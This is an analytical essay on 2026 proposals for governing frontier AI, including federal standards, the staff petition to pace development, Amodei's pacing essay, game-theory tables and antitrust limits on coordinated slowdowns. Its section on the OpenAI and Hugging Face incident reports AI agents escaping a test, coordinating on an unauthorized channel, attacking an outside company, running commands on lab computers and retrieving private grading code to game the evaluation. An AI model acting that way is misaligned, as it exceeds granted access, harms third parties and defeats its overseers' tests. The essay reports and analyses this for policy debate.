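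However, leaving states free to regulate AI would not by itself produce mandatory testing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, found that modest state bills resembling existing industry practice had become law, while the most demanding ones had failed.

### What standard would a model have to meet?

The FAA can refuse to certify an airliner because it has measurable requirements to check the design against. For example, a manufacturer has to show that everyone can get out of a full aircraft within 90 seconds using no more than half the exits. Under FAA guidance, a failure likely to destroy the aircraft should also happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate such failure rates because they can test parts until they break and have records from an enormous number of flights.

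Anthropic's framework contains no comparable number. It borrows California's definition of a catastrophe, which specifies the size of the harm, but does not specify how likely the harm must be before the risk counts as "significant". One evaluator might consider a 1% chance per year unacceptable, and another might doubt that anyone could tell 1% from 0.01%.

Better tests would only partly solve this. A test can measure how many software flaws a model finds, but the chance of a disaster also depends on who gets access to the model, how well its safeguards work and how quickly defenders repair their systems. Khan notes that even cyber and biological capabilities lack agreed evaluation methods. The problem is worse for loss of control and recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing more and more of the work of building their successors), where there is no accepted way to measure the risk at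 all. Khan was discussing OpenAI's plan, but both risks are also among Anthropic's four categories. In July, Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quoted a Google DeepMind employee who said that testers can check whether an AI behaves well, but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters."

Drugs may be a closer comparison than airplanes. The Food and Drug Administration approves a drug when its benefits outweigh its risks, without setting one permitted level of risk for every medicine. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in a text dated July 22, similarly defined protection as acceptable if it made a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. But drug regulators have evidence from clinical trials. Most of a drug's risks also fall on the patients who hope to benefit from it, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill people who had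 never used the model.

Amodei's objection to rigid lists explains why Anthropic left the standard vague, and he may be right that any number written in 2026 would soon look outdated. But a vague standard leaves a great deal to the evaluators' judgment. His comparison with aviation is convincing about who should make the final decision on a dangerous product, but AI regulators do not yet have tests comparable to the FAA's.

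The government was already stopping releases without any standard. Later in June, a Commerce Department export-control order forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The company spent two and a half weeks negotiating with officials who had no established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted, hoping to avoid a similar order. A vague legal test with a right of appeal would be better than this lack of procedure.

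### Altman and Hassabis ask for rules

The heads of Anthropic's two main rivals published their own proposals in July. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in the Financial Times on July 1 that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules" (quoted in Reece, 2026). He proposed a US-led international forum that would set standards, analyze AI's risks and make the technology available to countries and companies that followed the rules. He had raised the idea two weeks earlier at a lunch with heads of government (Semafor, *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*, 2026).

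Altman named the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, as one model. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) noted that this approach is difficult to apply to AI because inspectors can physically examine an enrichment plant, while outsiders see very little of the training that companies do inside data centers. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the companies' offer only if governments and civil society helped set the standards and the standards were enforceable.

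On July 14, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published his plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It proposed an AI standards body patterned on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Industry would provide most of the money. Companies would at first submit their models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them to enter the American market. If necessary, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

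| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest model | FAA | IAEA, for the international forum | FINRA |
| Who tests | The company, with review by an independent evaluator or government agency | The company and a federal testing center | An industry-funded standards body, working with federal agencies |
| Outside testing before release | Regular review, but no approval needed for each release | Compulsory | Voluntary at first, compulsory later |
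| Power to stop a release | Several options, including an agency or court order | None for the federal testers | None at first; later, models that fail stay off the US market |
| State laws | Keep them unless the federal law is at least as strong | Replace them with a federal law on the same risks | Not discussed |

OpenAI's entries for testing and state law come from its June plan, which would assign testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing office. CAISI would have to examine each frontier model before release but could not block it, and a company could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) added on OpenAI's behalf that states should copy each other's safety laws until Congress acted, and leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

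Hassabis's plan got the warmest reception. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, according to Fortune (2026), and Altman and Elon Musk praised it. Anthropic's Jack Clark called it "excellent". *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) cites a report that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA three days after Hassabis published his plan.

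Of the three plans, Hassabis's relies most on voluntary standards leading to law. The comparison with FINRA makes the voluntary first stage look stronger than it would be. Federal law requires nearly all firms that sell securities to the public to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them. A voluntary AI body would have no such power over a company that refused to take part. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year, but he gave no date for making the tests compulsory.

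Axios also reported a worry, which applied to all three men, that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Khan called audits and mandatory evaluations a "tollbooth" that a startup would reach just as it tried to join the frontier.

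This objection is not very persuasive against Anthropic's version, because a company that spends $1 billion a year on research can afford an evaluator. It is more persuasive against Hassabis's, which would define a frontier model by its test scores, whatever the size of its developer. A small company with an unusually efficient model would have to go through the same process as Google. The leading companies would also help design the first tests and provide most of the funding. Hassabis tried to limit their influence by giving independent members a majority on the board, and he wanted the body to eventually write its own secret tests.

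### The staff petition

On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published the petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. The signatories warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They wrote that society might need more time, but that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody had the tools to slow them all down together. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for doing so.

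The petition's signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, linked the petition to alarm that OpenAI's models had recently broken into another company's systems during a test. She reported that the companies wanted neutral, government-backed rules for verifying a slowdown and holding everyone to the same terms.

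The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the petition as companies. Signatures were unevenly spread across companies. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 (47%) were from Anthropic employees, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Zvi reproduced a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn staff counts, that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. By August 2 the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison.

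Some critics thought the petition asked for too little. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, called it "softpedaling" because it never mentioned that possibility. The AI Daily Brief reported the opposite objection from Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, who feared a global gatekeeper that would restrain American companies but not China. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky mocked the signatories for asking the government to stop the very work they were doing.

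Sinofsky's joke is a little unfair, since a company that stopped alone would mostly lose its position to less cautious rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the problem in those terms and reported that Altman, too, had discussed the "need" to slow down. But some signatories were senior enough to draft terms for an agreement themselves, and the petition contained none. In *STATEMENT*, New Jersey congressman Gottheimer (2026) endorsed the petition and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines and the first name on the list, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, even before the government got involved.

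## September 2026: the proposal for common safety standards and the reasons given

Amodei (2026), who had signed the staff petition, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, about six weeks after the petition. He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

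Amodei had changed his mind since January, when he thought it fundamentally impossible to slow AI down because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back, according to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*. An Anthropic researcher had also resigned in the week before the essay, with a dire warning about the threat AI poses to humanity, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

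Some press reports were unclear about what Amodei wanted to slow. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, wrote that Amodei was asking companies to slow their "rollout" of powerful tools. That would be a smaller change than the one he proposed, because a company that only delays its releases can keep training stronger models in private and use them to build the next ones. Under Amodei's proposal, companies would keep training models, but they would take "adequate time" to align each one (make it reliably do what its makers intend) and add safeguards, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

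### AI that speeds up AI development

One of Amodei's two reasons was recursive self-improvement. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI had become better at building the next generation of AI. Researchers use a model to write code and run experiments, which helps them build a better model sooner, and that model speeds up the next round. He feared that this loop could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems, and said companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

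A hypothetical example shows how safety work could fall behind. Suppose the first generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and each generation cuts the time needed for the next by a quarter. The fourth generation then takes about five months. If careful safety testing still takes three months, its share of the development time has grown from a quarter to more than half, and a company in a hurry will be tempted to cut testing. This outcome is not guaranteed, because AI may also speed up testing and a shortage of chips may slow development.

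Amodei used the term more loosely than his company had in June. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes an essay by the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, that reserved the term for a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Anthropic stressed then that nobody had reached that point, though it raised the possibility of a coordinated pause that others could verify. In September, Amodei applied the term to a process that was only "starting to happen", with people still in charge of much of the work.

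Outsiders can't easily check how far this process has gone. Amodei cited accounts by OpenAI and Anthropic of their own research, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives them a reason to make their progress look fast. In an interview published with the essay, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, he called exponential growth a "warning sign that we need to slow down". But the growth he described to senators in 2023 was already exponential, and he did not ask for a slowdown then. His argument depends on the growth having sped up, and the companies hold the best evidence of that.

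### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

His other reason was an incident that outsiders had investigated. In July, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on a large number of AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company with a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 joined the attack. According to an OpenAI account that Zvi quoted in November, five agents also used other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers on July 19. They changed the evaluation's settings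 and retrieved its private grading code.

Amodei described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets unrelated to its task, with some agents sacrificing themselves for the group's success. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored, so the attack was an extreme form of cheating on an exam. This more ordinary motive makes the episode easier to understand but hardly more reassuring, since it led hundreds of agents to attack an outside company.

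Amodei conceded that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He argued that the agents did little harm because they were not capable of more, and that a more capable group with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that in 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, such a group could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers under common control. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026) changed "persistent botnet" to "persistent bots", which omits that the agents would control other people's machines.

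Amodei put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. That is at least 20 times the White House's estimate of about $10 billion for NotPetya, the Russian malware that spread around the world in 2017.

Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*, called this "the testable claim" of the essay and expected to know the answer within a year. It will be hard to test because Amodei predicted what a badly aligned group of agents could be capable of doing. A 2027 without such an incident would not prove him wrong, since companies might have fixed the agents' behavior or been lucky.

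The incident is good evidence that current training methods can produce agents that cooperate in ways their developers never wanted, but much weaker evidence about how soon such agents could overwhelm the internet. That depends on how fast the agents' abilities grow and on the defenders, who will also have better AI.

Amodei also argued that the fault was not OpenAI's alone. He wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if this one had happened to it. This matters to his plan because a problem limited to one company could be fixed by that company, without a common standard.

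### What would companies do with the extra time?

People have proposed slowing AI since at least 2023, but Amodei thought the idea made little sense then, asking "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or cheating, so he thought trying to learn from them how to align dangerous systems was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026, he considered current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong otherwise. He thought that if slowing down gave researchers an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk. The public would also have more time to debate how to use the technology.

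He is right that researchers now have better material. They can recreate the conditions of an incident like July's, change the training, and see whether the behavior disappears. They couldn't do this when no model could carry out such an attack.

However, his comparison with bacteria also supports an argument against his plan. If future dangerous models differ from today's as much as today's differ from those of 2023, lessons learned now may not apply to them. Extra time is most useful just before models become dangerous, when the models in the laboratory are most like the dangerous ones. But nobody knows when that will be, and a company that waits for the ideal moment may miss it.

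He was also too dismissive of the earlier proposals. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. It proposed that companies use the time to develop shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. This proposal answers his question and closely resembles what he proposed three and a half years later. Alignment research may have needed better models, but work on common standards and a profession of evaluators could have begun in 2023.

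Amodei's dates suggest how sharp the slowdown would have to be. If the ability to take over the internet counts as a critical level and is 12 months away at full speed, companies would have to halve their pace to gain one extra year and cut it to a third to gain two. If it is six months away, they would have to cut their pace to a third to gain one year and to a fifth to gain two. Amodei promised that progress would "still seem fast", but at a fifth of the speed that is possible only if the starting speed is extraordinary.

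One company acting alone has achieved far less. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reported in December that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks.

### The three steps

Amodei wrote that companies and governments need not take the steps strictly in order, and that some would be much harder than others. The steps differ most in how much they depend on governments.

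| Step | What companies can do voluntarily | What needs governments |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Let outside examiners work inside the company; Anthropic committed to this at once | A law requiring the other frontier companies to do the same |
| Democratic coordination | Agree on common safety standards | Regulation covering every frontier company, help with negotiations, and legal permission for some agreements |
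| Global coordination | Very little | Agreements between states, and ways to verify them |

Embedded evaluators are outside examiners who have employee-like access to a company. Amodei called using them the key step in making any promise about pacing verifiable. Puel wrote that no AI company had previously committed to unilateral measures of this kind, but judged them modest. Puel's claim that they were the first is doubtful, because Anthropic's scaling policy committed it in 2023 to pause training under certain conditions, regardless of what its rivals did.

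Amodei described possible agreements of increasing ambition with China and other authoritarian states. He thought the most feasible was a ban on "certain narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI", such as making biological weapons. An agreement that everyone must test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder to reach. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still, and is described in Parekh's summary as "just on the edge of possible". Amodei considered a full pause unlikely any time soon.

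He argued that under a speed limit, each side would give up "relatively little strategic advantage" by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", according to ABC News. He compared it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country able to deter an attack. Those treaties are a mixed precedent. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers, which each side could count with satellites, but both countries then put more warheads on each missile. Training runs are harder to count than launchers, and AI companies have more ways than missile designers to get better results from the same equipment.

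Until there is such an agreement, American companies' lead over China limits how much democracies can slow down. Amodei acknowledged this and, according to Parekh, wanted to keep the lead as large as possible. He would deny China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and crack down on smuggling, theft of model weights and distillation (training a model on the output of a better one).

If Chinese companies continue at full speed, American companies can delay their work only by the length of their lead before they are caught. Suppose the Americans are nine months ahead and halve their pace. The Chinese companies catch up after 18 months, by which time the Americans have done nine months' work and so gained nine months of delay. Slowing more gently takes longer to use up the lead but gains the same nine months. On these assumptions, the extra year or two Amodei wanted would require a lead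 of a year or two.

The assumptions may be too pessimistic. *America First*, an essay about the debate over pacing, starts from the premise that only one country can produce a frontier model, so the United States might be able to slow down without China's agreement. If Chinese companies also depend partly on distilling American models, a slower American frontier would slow them too. But people who think the lead is secure have less reason to insist on chip controls, and Amodei wanted both the slowdown and the controls.

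### Common safety standards

In Amodei's summary of the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". He added that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support". The limits apply only to "unchecked" progress, so fast progress would be allowed as long as the checks keep up with it.

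Parekh's paraphrase of Amodei's essay gives more detail about the plan. Regulation would cover every frontier company in the United States, so that a company that slowed down would not lose ground to competitors. The industry would develop voluntary standards in parallel, with the government mediating, and a footnote includes a request for a waiver from competition law. Amodei therefore presented the voluntary standards from the start as working alongside regulation, not replacing it.

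Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, had suggested that companies run joint safety tests, share information and pool resources. An agreement to limit how fast each company improves its product would go much further than these fairly ordinary forms of coordination, and competition law is more likely to prevent it.

According to Parekh, Amodei preferred a series of capability "checkpoints". The companies would agree in advance that a model with a certain dangerous ability must also have certain safety properties. In Parekh's example, if a model can defeat common sandboxes, the sealed computing environments in which companies test models, the company would have to have the model's alignment certified before releasing it.

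At a checkpoint, a company must wait until it solves the alignment problem, and can then move on immediately. Unlike a pause of fixed length, this gives every company a commercial reason to invest in safety.

The alternative is to limit the inputs to AI progress, such as the computing power used in training or companies' internal use of AI to develop more AI. Amodei thought companies could game these limits more easily. If algorithms still double in efficiency every year, as they did when he testified in 2023, a fixed cap on computing would allow about twice as much effective training after one year and four times as much after two. A limit on internal use would also lead to disputes over whether particular work was research or product development.

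A checkpoint may miss a dangerous ability if the company does not look very hard for it. It is also much harder to certify that a model will never escape from a sandbox than to show that it can, and the word "certified" obscures that this is the hardest part of the proposal.

In the July incident, OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, so a checkpoint that applied only before release would have come too late. It would also have to cover companies' internal use of models. The agents did their damage as a group, and testing one agent at a time might not reveal what 700 of them can do together, so a useful standard would have to include tests on groups.

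### Why one company hesitates to slow down alone

ABC News noted that the leading companies could, in theory, choose to slow down, but Anthropic has always had a reason not to. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, quotes Anthropic's description of itself as "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, safety-focused companies should be at the frontier. If Anthropic slows down alone, it loses the position it took that risk to gain.

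A small example shows the problem. All its numbers are invented. Companies A and B each decide whether to pace or to race, and together they can earn 10 points of profit. They split the profit equally if they move at the same speed. If only one races, it gets 8 points and the other gets 2. Racing also makes an accident more likely, and an accident hurts both companies. The expected damage to each is zero if both pace, 2 points if one races and 4 points if both race. Subtracting the damage from the profit gives these results:

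| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **A races** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 6 points instead of 5 if B paces, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 point each, although both would get 5 by pacing. This can happen even if neither is reckless and both understand the danger.

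A shared standard can change the result if a company loses something by breaking it. Suppose a company caught racing loses 4 points. The loss could be a fine, or it could come from the rival's response. If B finds out and starts racing too, A drops from 5 points to 1 in the next round. The next table shows A's choice when B keeps to the standard.

| Chance of catching a breach | Expected penalty | A's result if it races | A's result if it paces |
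|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 5.6 | 5 |
| 25% | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 5 |

If nobody can check compliance, A races just as it would without the standard. Even a 10% chance of being caught is too low, because pacing becomes the better choice only above 25%. Doubling the penalty would halve the chance needed, but no penalty is large enough if there is no chance of being caught. Amodei was right to make verification part of the plan from the beginning.

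Recursive self-improvement, which Amodei gave as a reason for an agreement, would also make the agreement harder to keep. If a better model helps a company build the next one, a small lead can grow into a large one. If the company that races alone takes all 10 points of profit, it now gets 8 points after the accident damage, 3 more than it would get by pacing, and the chance of catching a breach has to exceed 75% to deter it. The threat of retaliation also weakens, because a rival that discovers the breach a few months late may no longer be able to catch up.

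The companies may be more afraid of an accident than the example assumes. Suppose the expected damage to each is 4 points if one company races and 5 if both do. If B paces, A now prefers to pace too, because racing would earn it 4 points instead of 5. If B races, A still prefers to race, because it would get 0 points instead of losing 2. In this version, the companies need no fines, but each has to be confident that the other is pacing. Amodei's essay makes the most sense if the heads of the companies see their situation this way. An outside evaluator who can report honestly on each company would then help a lot, even without the power to punish.

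Anthropic's later behavior roughly fits the first version. Parekh reported that the company adopted a 14-day waiting period before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, while Amodei asked for a law requiring everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. He was willing to accept the longer wait if his competitors had to accept it too.

### Voluntary standards alongside regulation

Amodei argues for pursuing both routes at once partly because legislation is slow. In his June essay, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. If dangerous agents could arrive within 6 to 12 months, a law that takes two years to pass and implement would come too late. Companies can sign an agreement much sooner. They can also revise it quickly when a test proves useless, which addresses his earlier worry about writing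 the wrong requirements into law.

A voluntary agreement can't bind a company that refuses to sign it. In the two-company example, B could stay out, race and collect 6 points while A kept its promise. With four or five companies, one holdout could undo the agreement among the rest, and the company with the most to gain from racing is the least likely to join. This is why Amodei wanted regulation to cover every frontier company. California's SB 53 does not solve this problem, because it does not require companies to include a common standard in their safety plans.

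In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, a professor and critic of technology companies, responded to Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf argued that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them, and that they are effective because the government can impose heavy fines. Without government enforcement, he argued, the industry captures the people who are supposed to monitor it.

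This is a strong objection to voluntary standards on their own. Karpf went further and wrote that Amodei "believes we ought to trust the AI industry to effectively regulate itself". That is unfair to the essay, because Amodei called on governments to require other companies to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, and he wanted regulation for every frontier company. In a November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

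Karpf made a stronger argument about Anthropic's interests. He granted that Amodei was sincere but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale of the company's shares. Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage". That promise is attractive to the leading company, but a company in fourth place may expect an agreement to limit progress to keep it there. Standards based on capability checkpoints would be fairer in this respect than a general speed limit, because a company that is behind could catch up freely until it reached them.

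Voluntary standards also risk weakening the pressure for a law, because legislators can say that the companies are already dealing with the problem. The 2023 White House commitments were meant as a stopgap too, and more than three years later Congress had still not passed a law to replace them. Amodei's summary of the second step sets no date for regulation to replace the companies' own standards.

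## Rival companies' answers and the antitrust problem

Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time on September 12. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI builds the Grok models, wrote on X that "Dario is right." Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis had agreed by the evening. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, suggested that people might remember September 12 as the day when "industry moguls vowed to limit themselves."

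Most of the rival companies promised very little. Musk's support was a surprise because he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, but he committed SpaceXAI to nothing specific. Hassabis called the direction correct and said the details "need working through". Altman made the only firm promise, that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators. In the post that SiliconANGLE reproduced, he agreed that companies should pace frontier AI development, but he did not mention common safety standards or how much slower OpenAI would go.

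Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. OpenAI may have had other reasons, but delaying a share sale costs more than posting on X, and Karpf had faulted Amodei for not doing so.

David Sacks, by then a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture". By September 15 Altman was taking a similar line himself. He wrote that pacing is not stopping and that OpenAI would not wait for Congress, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman*. According to ABC News, he welcomed a federal framework but did not think OpenAI needed a new law or an antitrust exemption before it could address safety. (An antitrust exemption is legal permission for competitors to make agreements that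 competition law might otherwise forbid.)

### What OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta wanted

OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules two days before Amodei's essay. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reported that the company wanted set testing procedures, independent assessment, incident reports and evaluation "gates" before release. Such gates are useful only if someone can block a release, but OpenAI's June plan gave federal testers no power to do so. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, found that OpenAI's policy statements did not address whether the testers should have that power.

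On September 21 OpenAI proposed US-led international technical standards for frontier AI. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI argued that alignment research has to keep up with capabilities and that shared standards would make safety evaluations less fragmented. The proposal was fairly close to Amodei's common safety standards, but Amodei wanted companies to agree on how fast to improve their models as well as how to test them. Mills also pointed out that the disputes would be over who sits on the standards bodies and who pays the evaluators.

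The other large companies were further apart, as Pielemeier and colleagues' comparison shows.

| Company | Before a model's release | Outside checks | On slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | The developer certifies its own model to a new industry-funded body under government supervision | Annual audits, at first of whether the company followed its own process | Hassabis called Amodei's direction correct |
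| Microsoft | A regulator licenses the model, and also the data centers used for training | Testing as part of the license | Its main policy statement dates from 2023 |
| Meta | No review; the government gets partly trained models and technical staff during training | None mentioned | A delay of "even by a month" could cost the United States its lead |

Google calls its proposed body the Federal AI Regulation Organization. It resembles the body Hassabis described in July, but self-certification is much weaker than his plan to eventually keep models that failed its tests off the American market. A company with a poor safety process could also do well in the initial audits Google proposes by following that process faithfully. Microsoft's licensing plan is the strictest of the three, but Microsoft published it three years before the essay and its chief executive has since endorsed Hassabis's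 plan, so it may no longer describe what the company wants.

Meta was the main dissenter, even though its chief AI scientist had signed the July petition. Mark Zuckerberg proposed giving the government access during training, which has some merit because a review at release would have come after July's escape. But he opposed making models wait for approval. If Meta stayed out of the common standards, the other companies would face the holdout problem that made Amodei want regulation for everyone.

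### Cohere's objection

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses, answered Amodei's essay with a blog post arguing that the calls for safety looked like a disguised anticompetitive scheme. Mills quotes him as saying that "market-dominant" companies would "define the rules and safety standards" for everybody else. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were reportedly planning a standards body at the time, and some critics feared it would leave out smaller companies and open-source developers.

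Anthropic does not appear to have answered Gomez directly. Sacks had made a related complaint in August, saying that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driver's licenses. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. This doesn't fully answer Gomez, because an industry can thrive with very few companies in it. Boeing and Airbus make nearly all the world's large airliners, although the high cost of designing one probably explains more of that than certification does.

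A better reply is that Anthropic's proposed law has revenue and spending thresholds, so a small rival would have no duties under it. But a private standards body would not have to set such thresholds. If large customers start to demand its certificate, a small company will have to meet a standard that its biggest competitors wrote, and will have no legislature to complain to. Gomez's objection is therefore much stronger against voluntary standards than against the regulation Anthropic wanted.

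### How competition law treats agreements between rivals

A company can slow down on its own without breaking competition law, but two companies that agree to slow down together might break it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade", and courts apply it in two very different ways.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, perhaps by producing something customers could not otherwise get. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit in a less harmful way.

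Courts skip these steps for a few kinds of agreement and treat them as illegal in themselves, or "per se". These include price-fixing, the best-known example, and agreements to limit output. Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's explanation that the probability that such practices are anticompetitive "is so high" that judges need not examine each one.

Safety is an awkward defense under either approach. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, so an industry could not defend itself by arguing that competition was too dangerous in its own field. AI companies might persuade a court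 that a catastrophe affecting people who never bought their products is different, but Felstead doubts that their lawyers would want to rely on that argument.

### A shared test, a threat warning and an agreed delay

Suppose Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agree on one test of whether a model can break out of a sandbox. Each runs the test, publishes the result and decides its own next step. The agreement does not limit what anyone can sell, and it may help competition by letting customers compare models. A court would very probably apply the rule of reason and allow it. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation in 2025, although Lawfare suggests that they may have kept to models already on the market because they feared regulators.

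A shared test carries the danger Gomez described. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit learned that the National Fire Protection Association was about to approve plastic conduit in its model electrical code. Citing the risk of toxic fumes in a fire, they recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, and won by 394 votes to 390. A plastics manufacturer sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to give the steel makers antitrust immunity. The case is a good precedent for Cohere because it shows that existing law can punish large companies that manipulate a safety standard to keep a rival out.

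Sharing threat information is also fairly safe. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, cites Anthropic's finding that Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges for distillation. If Anthropic sends OpenAI the network addresses and typical behavior of those accounts, both companies can protect themselves and still compete on everything else. The rule of reason should favor them, as long as they do not also share prices, customer lists or release plans. Their legal position would be weaker if they agreed to cut off a particular customer, because a court could treat that as a boycott.

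An agreed delay is much riskier legally, even though it may differ only slightly from a lawful one. Anthropic can adopt its 14-day wait before using a new model to develop the next one if it does so on its own. Companies can also all obey a law requiring a 60-day wait, which Amodei wanted. But if Anthropic and OpenAI promise each other to wait 60 days, they have agreed as competitors to slow product development, and a court could find that illegal per se without considering whether the wait improved safety.

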